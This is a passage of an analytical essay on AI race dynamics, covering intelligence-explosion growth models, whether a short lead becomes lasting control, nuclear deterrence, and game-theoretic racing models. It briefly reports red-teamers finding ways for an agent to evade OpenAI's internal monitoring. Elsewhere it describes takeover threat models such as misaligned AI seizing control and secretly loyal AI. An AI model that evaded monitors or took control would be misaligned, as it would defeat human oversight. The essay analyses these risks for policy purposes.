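Local politics can also limit compute. Companies cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A small group that rents its chips avoids planning disputes, but a government can order the cloud provider to cut the group off. Chan and colleagues want governments and data centre operators to prepare ways to pause particular AI research projects, which would make such an order easier to carry out.

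### What a small group can still do

A small group will probably not build superintelligence first. It would need to discover a method that the large companies had missed, and then finish before they copied it. This can't be ruled out, since nobody has shown that every route to superintelligence needs enormous experiments. But the large companies could make progress with the algorithms they already have.

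It has a much better chance of making other people's AI safer, because safety researchers don't need to be ahead of everyone else. A method that works on a three-month-old model may well work on the latest one, so free models are more useful to safety researchers than to someone trying to build the most advanced model. Some of the work is also cheap. The agents in Anthropic's trial on supervising stronger models used only about $18,000 of compute.

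Finding weaknesses in a frontier company's safeguards can take very few people. Two researchers, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, recently spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that they found several ways for an agent to avoid detection, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

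OpenAI may already have been planning that change, and the researchers could do the work only because the company gave them deep access. A company can refuse such access, or accept only the advice that is easiest to follow. Even so, two people examined a system at one of the world's richest AI companies and found serious gaps that its staff had left open. They could not have competed with that company by training a model.

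Small groups can also try to persuade the people in charge. Alan Chan, the first author of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, works at GovAI, a research institute that does not train frontier models. His co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They ask governments to consider restricting AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, by making them report how far they have automated their research and requiring independent tests before they use new models internally.

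This is weaker evidence of influence than the monitoring case. Pachocki and Clark may have held these views already, and a signature does not commit a company to anything. Two months later, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI capabilities that used a measure Pachocki suggested, but there is no sign that the paper led to the proposal. It is still reasonable for a small group to try persuasion, because it takes few resources and only a few companies and governments have to listen. The group would have to accept that someone else will make the decision.

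## Does a lead of a few months become lasting control?

The leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the best free model is about three months behind the best paid models. Shulman and Armstrong thought an intelligence explosion could turn such a gap into a lead of many generations of technology. Whether the leader would gain lasting control depends on how progress speeds up as AI improves, and on whether the leader can do anything decisive with a better system before its rivals have one too.

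### The growth equation

The usual way to model an intelligence explosion is to make the speed of progress depend on how capable AI already is:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here *A* is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and *k* is a constant. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the times shrink so quickly that their total is finite. Capability would then become infinite at some date t*, shown on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Something the equation leaves out would have to slow growth before that date.

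The value of *r* comes from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is always slower than exponential, because 1 − β is below 1.

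AI changes this because better AI also means more researchers. Ord follows recent work in which *A* stands for efficiency, meaning how much research labour a given amount of compute can do. If a company has compute *C*, then L = C·A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

So *r* = 1 + λ − β, and growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.2; swapping them gives 0.8. The calculation holds compute constant, so any explosion would come from software alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance that a software loop would keep accelerating at roughly even. Ord points out that the equation accounts for growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence, so it may understate what is possible.

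### A three-month lag

Suppose two companies follow the same curve and the second is three months behind. If capability grows exponentially, doubling every six months, the leader is always 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, times as capable as the follower.

If *r* is 2, the solution to the equation is A = 1/(k(t* − t)), so capability is inversely proportional to the time left before the asymptote. When the leader has *T* months left, the follower has *T* + 3. The leader is therefore (T + 3)/T, or 1 + 3/T, times as capable as the follower.

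| Time left before the leader's asymptote | Leader's advantage, exponential growth | Leader's advantage, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 1 week | 1.4 times | about 14 times |

The follower has not slowed down and will still reach the leader's present level in three months, but by then the leader will have moved much further ahead. If *r* were 0, capability would rise in a straight line and the leader's relative advantage would shrink. A year after the leader started from zero, it would be a third more capable than the follower, and after two years only a seventh more capable.

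The figures are very sensitive to *r*. If *r* is 1.5, the ratios in the last column are squared, and the leader is almost 200 times as capable with a week to go. If *r* is 3, the ratios shrink to their square roots, because more of the growth happens in the final moments.

### Growth without an asymptote

The equation treats progress as continuous, but AI improves in rounds, as each model helps to build the next. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He proves that capability can become infinite by a certain date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, because each round adds a finite amount and infinitely many rounds would have to fit before that date.

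In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets this condition. AI systems that do research double the speed of the computers they run on, which halves the time they need for the next doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if a round of improvement can never take less than a week, no more than about 52 rounds fit into a year, and speed can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds.

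Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Replacing today's best chipmaking technology takes decades, and designing a better pretraining run takes months. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, so the gains would probably run out quickly.

Growth can still be faster than exponential without an asymptote. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and each three-month round adds A² to it. It then grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The leader is first 2 times as capable as a follower one round behind, then 3, 7 and 43 times. This advantage keeps growing for as long as the pattern lasts.

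Ord describes a path he finds quite plausible, in which growth accelerates while AI takes over research and shortens the rounds. Once the rounds cannot get much shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than before, and eventually levels off. In that case the three-month lead has a maximum value. If capability ends up doubling every month, the leader will be 8 times as capable as the follower, or about 90 times if it doubles every two weeks.

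When the leader levels off, the follower keeps climbing and reaches the same level three months later. The leader is therefore far ahead for only a short time. To turn this lead into lasting control, it must use that time to stop the follower or to take something the follower cannot copy.

Neither company could be sure which path it was on. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period cannot prove that growth will or won't reach an asymptote. He suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times, which would at least show whether those times were still getting shorter.

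### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that growth could stay this fast for long enough. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have given, because many things grow explosively for a while and then slow down. For example, a well-known 1960 model based on hyperbolic growth predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth later slowed.

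Thorstad expects ideas for improving AI to get harder to find, as they have in other fields. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved steadily from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put far more money and people into research as its productivity fell 18-fold. Chips also need energy and expensive factories, and transistors cannot shrink much below the size of a few atoms.

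In the growth equation, β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Thorstad's evidence suggests that β may be large, but it doesn't show that β is larger than λ. His point about bottlenecks is a stronger objection, because the equation leaves them out. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process almost instant and cannot speed up the rest, the whole process gets only about ten times faster.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. For example, the computing power available for chess has grown exponentially, but computers' ratings have risen only linearly. Ord explains that this is weak evidence because a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so a linear rise in ratings means exponential growth in the odds of winning. The same problem affects the worked example, because a company whose AI is 14 times as efficient does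 not have 14 times as much power over its rivals.

These doubts count heavily against infinite or near-infinite growth, but less against a dangerous lead. Even if bottlenecks limited AI research to ten times its normal speed, a company that reached that speed first would make two and a half years of ordinary progress during a three-month lead. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

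### Could the leader disarm a nuclear rival?

Delaney describes how a small lead might become dominance. The first group to automate AI research pulls further ahead, interferes with its rivals' AI projects, and builds an economic, industrial and finally military advantage. It may also invent new kinds of weapons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

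To dominate a country with nuclear weapons, which the Aztecs lacked, the leader would have to be able to destroy or block those weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that rivals have so far been safe partly because military technology improved slowly, giving each side time to protect its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after an attack. If the United States had suddenly acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to attack. Automated military research could produce a similar or much larger leap.

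James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is the fullest reply. He answers every version of the argument at once by asking what even a superintelligence could not do. A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers in the air and buried stores of weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of machines would have to work perfectly the first time. A superintelligence could simulate the attack, but the simulation would depend on assumptions it could not check. It also could not predict a decision a general made by tossing a coin in private.

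Fearon argues that a nearly perfect defence would be no easier, because the other side could stop relying on ordinary missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. If AI made it possible to track submarines in the open ocean, Russia could move some of its own to Lake Baikal. A desperate country might even hide weapons near its enemy's cities in advance. Fearon admits that these measures would be expensive and dangerous.

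He uses North Korea as an example of what even a small arsenal can do. Its population is about 7 per cent of America's and its economy is tiny, but it is quite safe from invasion. America has far more wealth and weapons, yet it has not persuaded North Korea to give up its nuclear programme. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country that AI has made much richer may still lose such a crisis if its opponent cares more about the outcome.

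*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, makes a similar case. It argues that an attack that destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would still be a terrible gamble, because a country with 600 warheads would have 30 left. Some countries also have systems that can retaliate even after an attack has disabled their command networks.

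The best answer to Fearon comes from Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, which argues that an attacker with better AI could find ways round each new defence faster than the defender could build the next, even though countries can dig tunnels and build decoys fairly quickly. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale suggests this might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which could make leaders more willing to attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff might leave some countries vulnerable before they could adapt.

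However, a defender can rely on weapons it already has. Russia has submarines and mobile launchers, and an attacker would have to be almost certain of destroying them all. A three-month lead therefore seems unlikely to let anyone safely disarm Russia or China, unless AI can do something much stranger than improve weapons. Fearon makes an exception for mind control, and offers no defence against AI that could reliably brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. His argument also doesn't cover countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them.

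### Factories and tests

Fearon imagines an AI that works out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well. Before that design becomes a usable weapon, someone still has to build the factories, settle thousands of small questions about production, and teach an army to use the drones. People in different parts of the organisation will disagree about many of these decisions, and greater intelligence will not necessarily settle those disagreements.

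Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers choosing which ideas to test. The more intelligent researchers chose better, but their tests took just as long as anyone else's. Even a researcher who always chose the best available idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as they often are in the physical world, and 9.4 when tests were 100 times faster, as they can be in software.

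Luuk also made the researchers wait for permission before some steps. In the digital version, this reduced the most intelligent researchers' advantage over ordinary ones from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The most intelligent researchers had wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting took up a larger share of their total time. The result follows largely from Luuk's assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to replace some physical tests with simulations and to design the others much better.

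How fast manufacturing can grow is just as important. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) guesses that, soon after AI can do all human work, the world's machines and factories could double in about a year. At that rate, a three-month lead would give the leader only 19 per cent more equipment. If factories doubled every month, the same lead would give it eight times as much equipment as its rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse think automated industry might eventually grow that fast or faster, but people would have to build the first robots.

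The leader's software could therefore be years ahead while its armed forces had hardly changed. This makes digital attacks the most plausible way to use a short lead. A country that disrupted its rival's training runs or data centres might extend a three-month lead to a year without building new factories, although the rival would still have its nuclear weapons.

### Copying and espionage

According to Forethought, the strongest objection to the idea that one country could pull away from all the others is that the others can copy it. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power to think with. Even that graph made similar systems much easier to build. A follower can also buy a chip or a robot and take it apart.

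Espionage can shorten a lead further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major laboratories assume Chinese intelligence has probably already got in. This account is second-hand and the experts are anonymous, but it agrees with what former officials told Harris and Harris. In the worked example with *r* at 2, if spies cut the lag from three months to two weeks when the leader has a month left, the leader's advantage falls from a factor of 4 to about 1.5.

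The thief also needs compute. In the growth equation, the speed of progress is proportional to C^λ. If λ is 0.5 and the thief has a tenth of the leader's compute, it will progress about a third as fast from the same starting point. The theft would close the gap, but the gap would immediately start to reopen, so the thief would have to keep stealing. Export controls on chips and protection for model weights are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

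A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would fall sharply once no human knew the important secrets, because nobody can place a human spy among AI systems doing research in a data centre. The reader thinks a head start of years would definitely let even a small country outgrow everyone else, and that a few months might be enough, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is possible, but it assumes that the leader can trust its AI systems to keep secrets. The leader would also have to protect its model weights until humans no longer knew the secrets, and current security gives little reason to think it could.

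### What a state could do with the lead

A state might try to win without fighting, by outgrowing other countries. When countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if growth becomes faster than exponential, the biggest economy grows fastest and may eventually produce nearly everything. Forethought points out that the rest of the world could respond by trading among themselves, so the leader would need to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but would have about 70 per cent if its share grew as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution.

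The leading country's own companies would probably make its lead harder to keep. They would earn a great deal by selling AI to German factories, for example, and Germany would then own many of the new robots. To stay ahead, the government would have to stop such sales and accept that the country would be poorer in the short term. Forethought thinks the United States and its allies could do this more easily as a group, since they already produce more than half of world output and already restrict chip exports to China.

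Even then, other countries would catch up once technology stopped improving, unless the leading state had taken resources they could not get back. Forethought's main example is solar energy in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions mineral rights, patents and the best sites for power stations. All of these take much longer than three months to acquire, so the state would first have to extend its lead, probably by obstructing other countries' AI.

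### What a company could do with it

A company can coordinate itself more easily than a country can, for example by refusing profitable sales that would help a rival. But it has no army, and it owns a tiny part of the world's machines and buildings, which Forethought values at about $400 trillion. Suppose a company has a monopoly on the best AI and somehow acquires $1 trillion of equipment that can reproduce itself. It would need nine doublings to reach $512 trillion and overtake everyone else. It could finish in nine months if each doubling took a month, but if each took a year, its rivals would almost certainly catch up long before then. Forethought considers it plausible but unlikely that a company would succeed.

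Taking over a government might be quicker than outgrowing the rest of the world. Fearon cites research on the danger that someone in charge of an AI project could make its systems secretly loyal to one person. If officials and soldiers came to rely on those systems, that person might not need any factories to take power. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* calls this kind of dictatorship "all-too-plausible". In the version of *AI 2027* in which people keep control, the government partly nationalises AI before it is too late, and the chief executive has to share power with a committee.

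Nuclear weapons would help little against this kind of takeover, because a government cannot use them on its own capital. A nuclear power may therefore have more to fear from a company on its own territory than from a foreign state with the same lead. But the government can stop the company much more easily, as the United States showed with its letter to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To avoid such a letter, a company would have to hide what it was doing, or make the government so dependent on its AI that officials were afraid to switch it off.

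## Do governments make the race more or less careful?

A government that can switch off a company's AI can also tell the company to slow down or speed up. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the dangers of superhuman AI with cadets and staff at West Point. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent superhuman AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, which quotes Chalmers's account, drew opposing replies from two readers. One preferred two governments to many private groups, because two parties have some chance of making a deal. The other replied that governments have "some really scary terminal values".

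Both readers may be right, because governments could reduce the number of competitors in the race and also make those that remain more hostile to one another. A mathematical model from 2013 can be used to compare the two effects.

### A race in which safety costs time

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

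Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, but if *e* is 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, an attitude close to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Suppose all the teams know one another's abilities, and the best team leads the second by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

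s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. It therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If the enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.2.

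The size of the lead depends on luck. If each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and *e* is no greater than 1, averaging over all possible leads gives the chance of disaster with *n* teams:

1 − [1 − (1 − e)^(n+1)] / [e(n + 1)]

This formula gives the following chances of disaster.

| Number of teams | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 42% | 67% |
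| 3 | 32% | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% | 83% |

These are calculations from the model, not forecasts. Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, or between the United States and China. The table is more useful for comparing one race with another than for estimating how dangerous either would be.

### Fewer racers, more hostility

Suppose five companies are racing with an enmity of 0.5. Their governments merge them into two national projects, each of which thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster stays at about 67 per cent, because the greater hostility almost exactly cancels the benefit of having fewer racers. If the two projects had been no more hostile than the companies, the chance would have fallen to 42 per cent.

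Governments can do less good by reducing the number of teams if the race is already small. Three companies with an enmity of 0.5 have a 53 per cent chance of disaster. Merging them into two national projects makes the race more dangerous if it raises the enmity above about 0.69. An article from UNU-MERIT, a research institute of the United Nations University, describes a later model in which only the strongest teams enter a winner-takes-all race, because entering is expensive and most teams would probably lose. The article concludes that reducing the number of teams is not the top priority. That still seems reasonable, since compute now costs frontier developers tens of billions of dollars a year.

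States would plausibly be more hostile to each other than companies would. A government that loses the race to a hostile superpower may fear for its country's independence, whereas a company that loses may go bankrupt, but its staff can look for jobs with the winner. But rival companies can be bitter enemies too, and two allied governments might trust each other more than their companies do.

The model also includes how much ability matters compared with taking risks. If abilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, a team gains less by cutting corners. When abilities are public, this change reduces the danger as much as halving the enmity would. For two states with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 42 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think technology largely determines how much ability matters, though they suggest steering research towards methods that offer little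 reward for recklessness. Governments might also influence it through chips. If the country with the most compute will almost certainly win, its rival gains little by skipping safety tests.

Governments could also make winning less important. The UNU-MERIT article suggests that governments offer to buy an AI that falls somewhat short of the best, which would create a second prize. They could also base the winner's tax rate on how safe its AI is, and tax a dangerous system so heavily that the state would in effect own it. These measures could work on companies that want money, but they would do little to restrain a state that wants to avoid domination. A government also could not collect the tax from a company that had become stronger than it.

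### Knowing more about rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated what happens when teams know less about one another. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when abilities range from 0 to 1.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
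| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's ability, even its own. A team then can't tell whether the race is close, so a small cut in safety improves its chance of winning only slightly. If everyone can see that two teams are almost level, a small cut may decide the race. Real teams can be quite ignorant of their own ability in this sense, because they know how much money and talent they have but not how hard the remaining problems are.

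The risk can be greatest when each team knows only its own ability. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety in case its rival is stronger, even if the rival is in fact weaker. Two moderately hostile teams would therefore be safer if they also knew each other's ability, but this knowledge can increase the risk when teams are very hostile. If hostility (*e*) is 1 and abilities range from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster for two teams rises from 33 to 42 per cent when they learn each other's ability.

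Governments bring spies, compulsory tests and reporting rules, all of which spread knowledge about who is ahead. The model's argument against spreading that knowledge doesn't cover inspections of how careful a rival is being, because the teams in the model learn only how capable their rivals are. An inspector who confirms that a rival has paused gives a government a reason to pause as well, while a leaked test score may only show that the rival is two months behind.

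### A race between two governments

RAND's 2025 study of the race to AGI used a different model, in which two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The model leaves out companies' own decisions and assumes that exactly one of the countries will build AGI. That country gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below one half, to *x*. If at least one country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

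If one country accelerates and its rival does not, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate. If *c* is larger, each country prefers the baseline pace as long as its rival keeps to it.

For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2. One country's payoffs are as follows.

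| Shared cost | Its own choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | Baseline | 6 | 3 |
| c = 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| c = 3 | Baseline | 6 | 1 |
| c = 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

If the rival holds back, holding back is better whenever *c* is more than half the difference between winning and losing, even if accelerating would make victory certain. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is better however large *c* is, because RAND assumes that one reckless country does all the damage and a second adds nothing to the danger. If a second reckless country made a disaster more likely, it might be better to hold back even against a rival that was racing. RAND acknowledges that changing this assumption would change the game.

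RAND also considered a race that lasts for many rounds, in which AGI could arrive in any round and both countries earn income from ordinary AI until it does. Restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the income from ordinary AI then matters more. In the example with a cost of 1, if both countries stick to the pace they choose, a 10 per cent chance of AGI each round means the baseline pace needs to earn only about 0.11 more per round than accelerating to offset the temptation to race. At a 50 per cent chance, it needs to earn 1 more. Governments that wait for clear signs of an intelligence explosion before they negotiate may therefore find it harder to agree.

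*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, calculates how likely a disaster has to be for restraint to make sense. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control, *W* the value of winning and *D* the harm of losing control. A country that trusts its rival to hold back should also hold back if *qD* > (1 − *q*)*W*, or equivalently if *q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more.

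The worse it would be to lose the race, the more a country needs to trust its rival before holding back, although this threshold stays the same. Suppose *q* is 10 per cent, winning is worth 1, losing control is worth −20 and losing the race is worth −1. Under the essay's rules, with each side equally likely to win if both race, a country should hold back if it is at least 45 per cent sure that its rival will. If losing the race is worth −3, it needs to be at least 62 per cent sure. A government that fears conquest would therefore need better evidence of its rival's restraint than a company that fears losing customers.

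Governments may find restraint easier in one respect. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a decision-maker might want superintelligence quickly, even at great risk, because it might save them from ageing and death. The essay's author thought chief executives might well take this into account but doubted that people in government did. If so, *W* may be larger for the head of an AI company than for a president.

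### The case against racing

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. By racing, they mean making speed the main aim of AI policy. A racing country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. Katzke and Futerman had made a similar argument about superintelligence, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say more about how speed affects safety work.

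They describe five kinds of catastrophe:

- Misaligned AI could take over.
- A small group could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse of society.
- People could gradually hand over their power to AI systems that each did what its user wanted.

Solving alignment would directly prevent only the first of these. Preventing the others requires laws, agreements and stronger institutions, and AI can speed those up only so much, because people have to debate them and get used to them.

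Racing would also make technical safety research less useful. Much of this research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if the developer will carry on regardless. Researchers would also have less time to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaced it. If racing doubled the speed of progress, they would have half as long.

Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need advanced models, both as subjects of study and as research tools, so slower AI means slower safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing would still leave safety research less advanced at each level of AI capability. They are probably right unless AI speeds up safety research at least as much as everything else. It may not speed it up that much, because developers in a race have a strong reason to use their AI researchers to make the next model more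 capable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also revise the usual payoffs. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because spies or saboteurs could wipe out the lead and the winner might lose control of its AI. A country that expects its rival to hold back then gains nothing by racing.

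The numbers show only how Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank the outcomes, and the revised ranking is a tie, so someone slightly more optimistic about victory would still prefer to race. They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think this certainty is unrealistic, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. An American government that raced because it assumed China was racing could therefore make that assumption true.

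In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), a paper for scholars of international relations, the political scientist Matthew Rendall joins Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung in warning that a country that races might lose the race, start a war or lose control of its own AI. They add that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe. If each acts on its own judgement, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. This is another reason to want fewer racers, since each additional one might underestimate the danger.

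Rendall and colleagues also propose that countries share their safety methods, because no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A government could similarly share a good alignment technique, even with a country it didn't trust, though it might hesitate if the technique also made AI a more reliable weapon.

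### Aschenbrenner's reply

Some supporters of racing agree that misalignment is a serious danger and think this makes a lead more valuable. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader could spend part of it on alignment. He thought treaties would be too unstable to rely on, because each side would be tempted to abandon them and race.

*Racing to the Precipice* supports him up to a point, because it models the leader's safety as the lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e). With an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But if the effort to pull ahead doubles the enmity too, safety stays at 0.4. If China also speeds up in response and the lead stays at 0.2, safety falls to 0.2. In this model, racing makes the leader safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity.

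Some ways of keeping a lead are therefore better than others. Protecting model weights from theft preserves a lead without speeding up anyone's research, and it gives a rival little reason to object. Chip controls may also widen the lead without hurrying American developers, but they are more likely to increase China's hostility. Cutting safety rules to build the next model sooner sacrifices the caution that the lead was supposed to allow.

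Rendall and colleagues object that the plan works only if the government wants to use its lead for safety. They say the Trump administration has announced that it wants to dominate AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The administration did force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but apparently because it worried about misuse, not misalignment. Anthropic, a private company in a close race, has since delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks to work on security and alignment. Companies can also be willing to give up part of a lead for safety, and so far there is little evidence that governments are more willing.

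### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The argument for an American race is much weaker if China isn't racing. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of an escalating race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" and says China's strategy puts long-term development first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026) found that Chinese companies were rushing to build excellent models but talked less than American ones about AGI as a turning point in history. In April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan told Congress in written testimony that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole were more focused on several other races.

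According to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), officials in Beijing want people to use AI throughout the economy, in ways the state can monitor and steer. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI and challenged American influence over the rules for AI (*Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order*, AsiaOne, 2026). China is competing for influence, but a state that hoped to monopolise superintelligence would have little reason to encourage its companies to give their models away.

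Some Chinese scholars also doubt AI's economic benefits. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes an article by Jiang Yuhao, who argues that productivity gains have mostly gone to data centre operators and software developers. Jiang was responding to Trump's order that federal agencies replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The name change and one scholar's scepticism don't show whether either country is racing to build superintelligence.

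Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three reasons in 2025 to think that neither the United States nor China was truly racing. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, many of the best models were open-weight, and researchers still moved between laboratories and countries. But Chinese officials had reportedly told leading researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Rendall and colleagues pointed out that Washington had loosened some chip controls, which a country determined to win would be unlikely to do. However, it tightened others in November 2026.

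American companies also benefit when people believe there is a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry has used competition with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and less regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret in Washington that linking a proposal to China will get it through. The companies' interest is a good reason to be suspicious of their claims, but it doesn't make those claims false. The sceptics are also less independent of one another than they look. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who thinks American actors largely invented the race, co-wrote the paper behind much of Transformer's article, and both papers by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite him.

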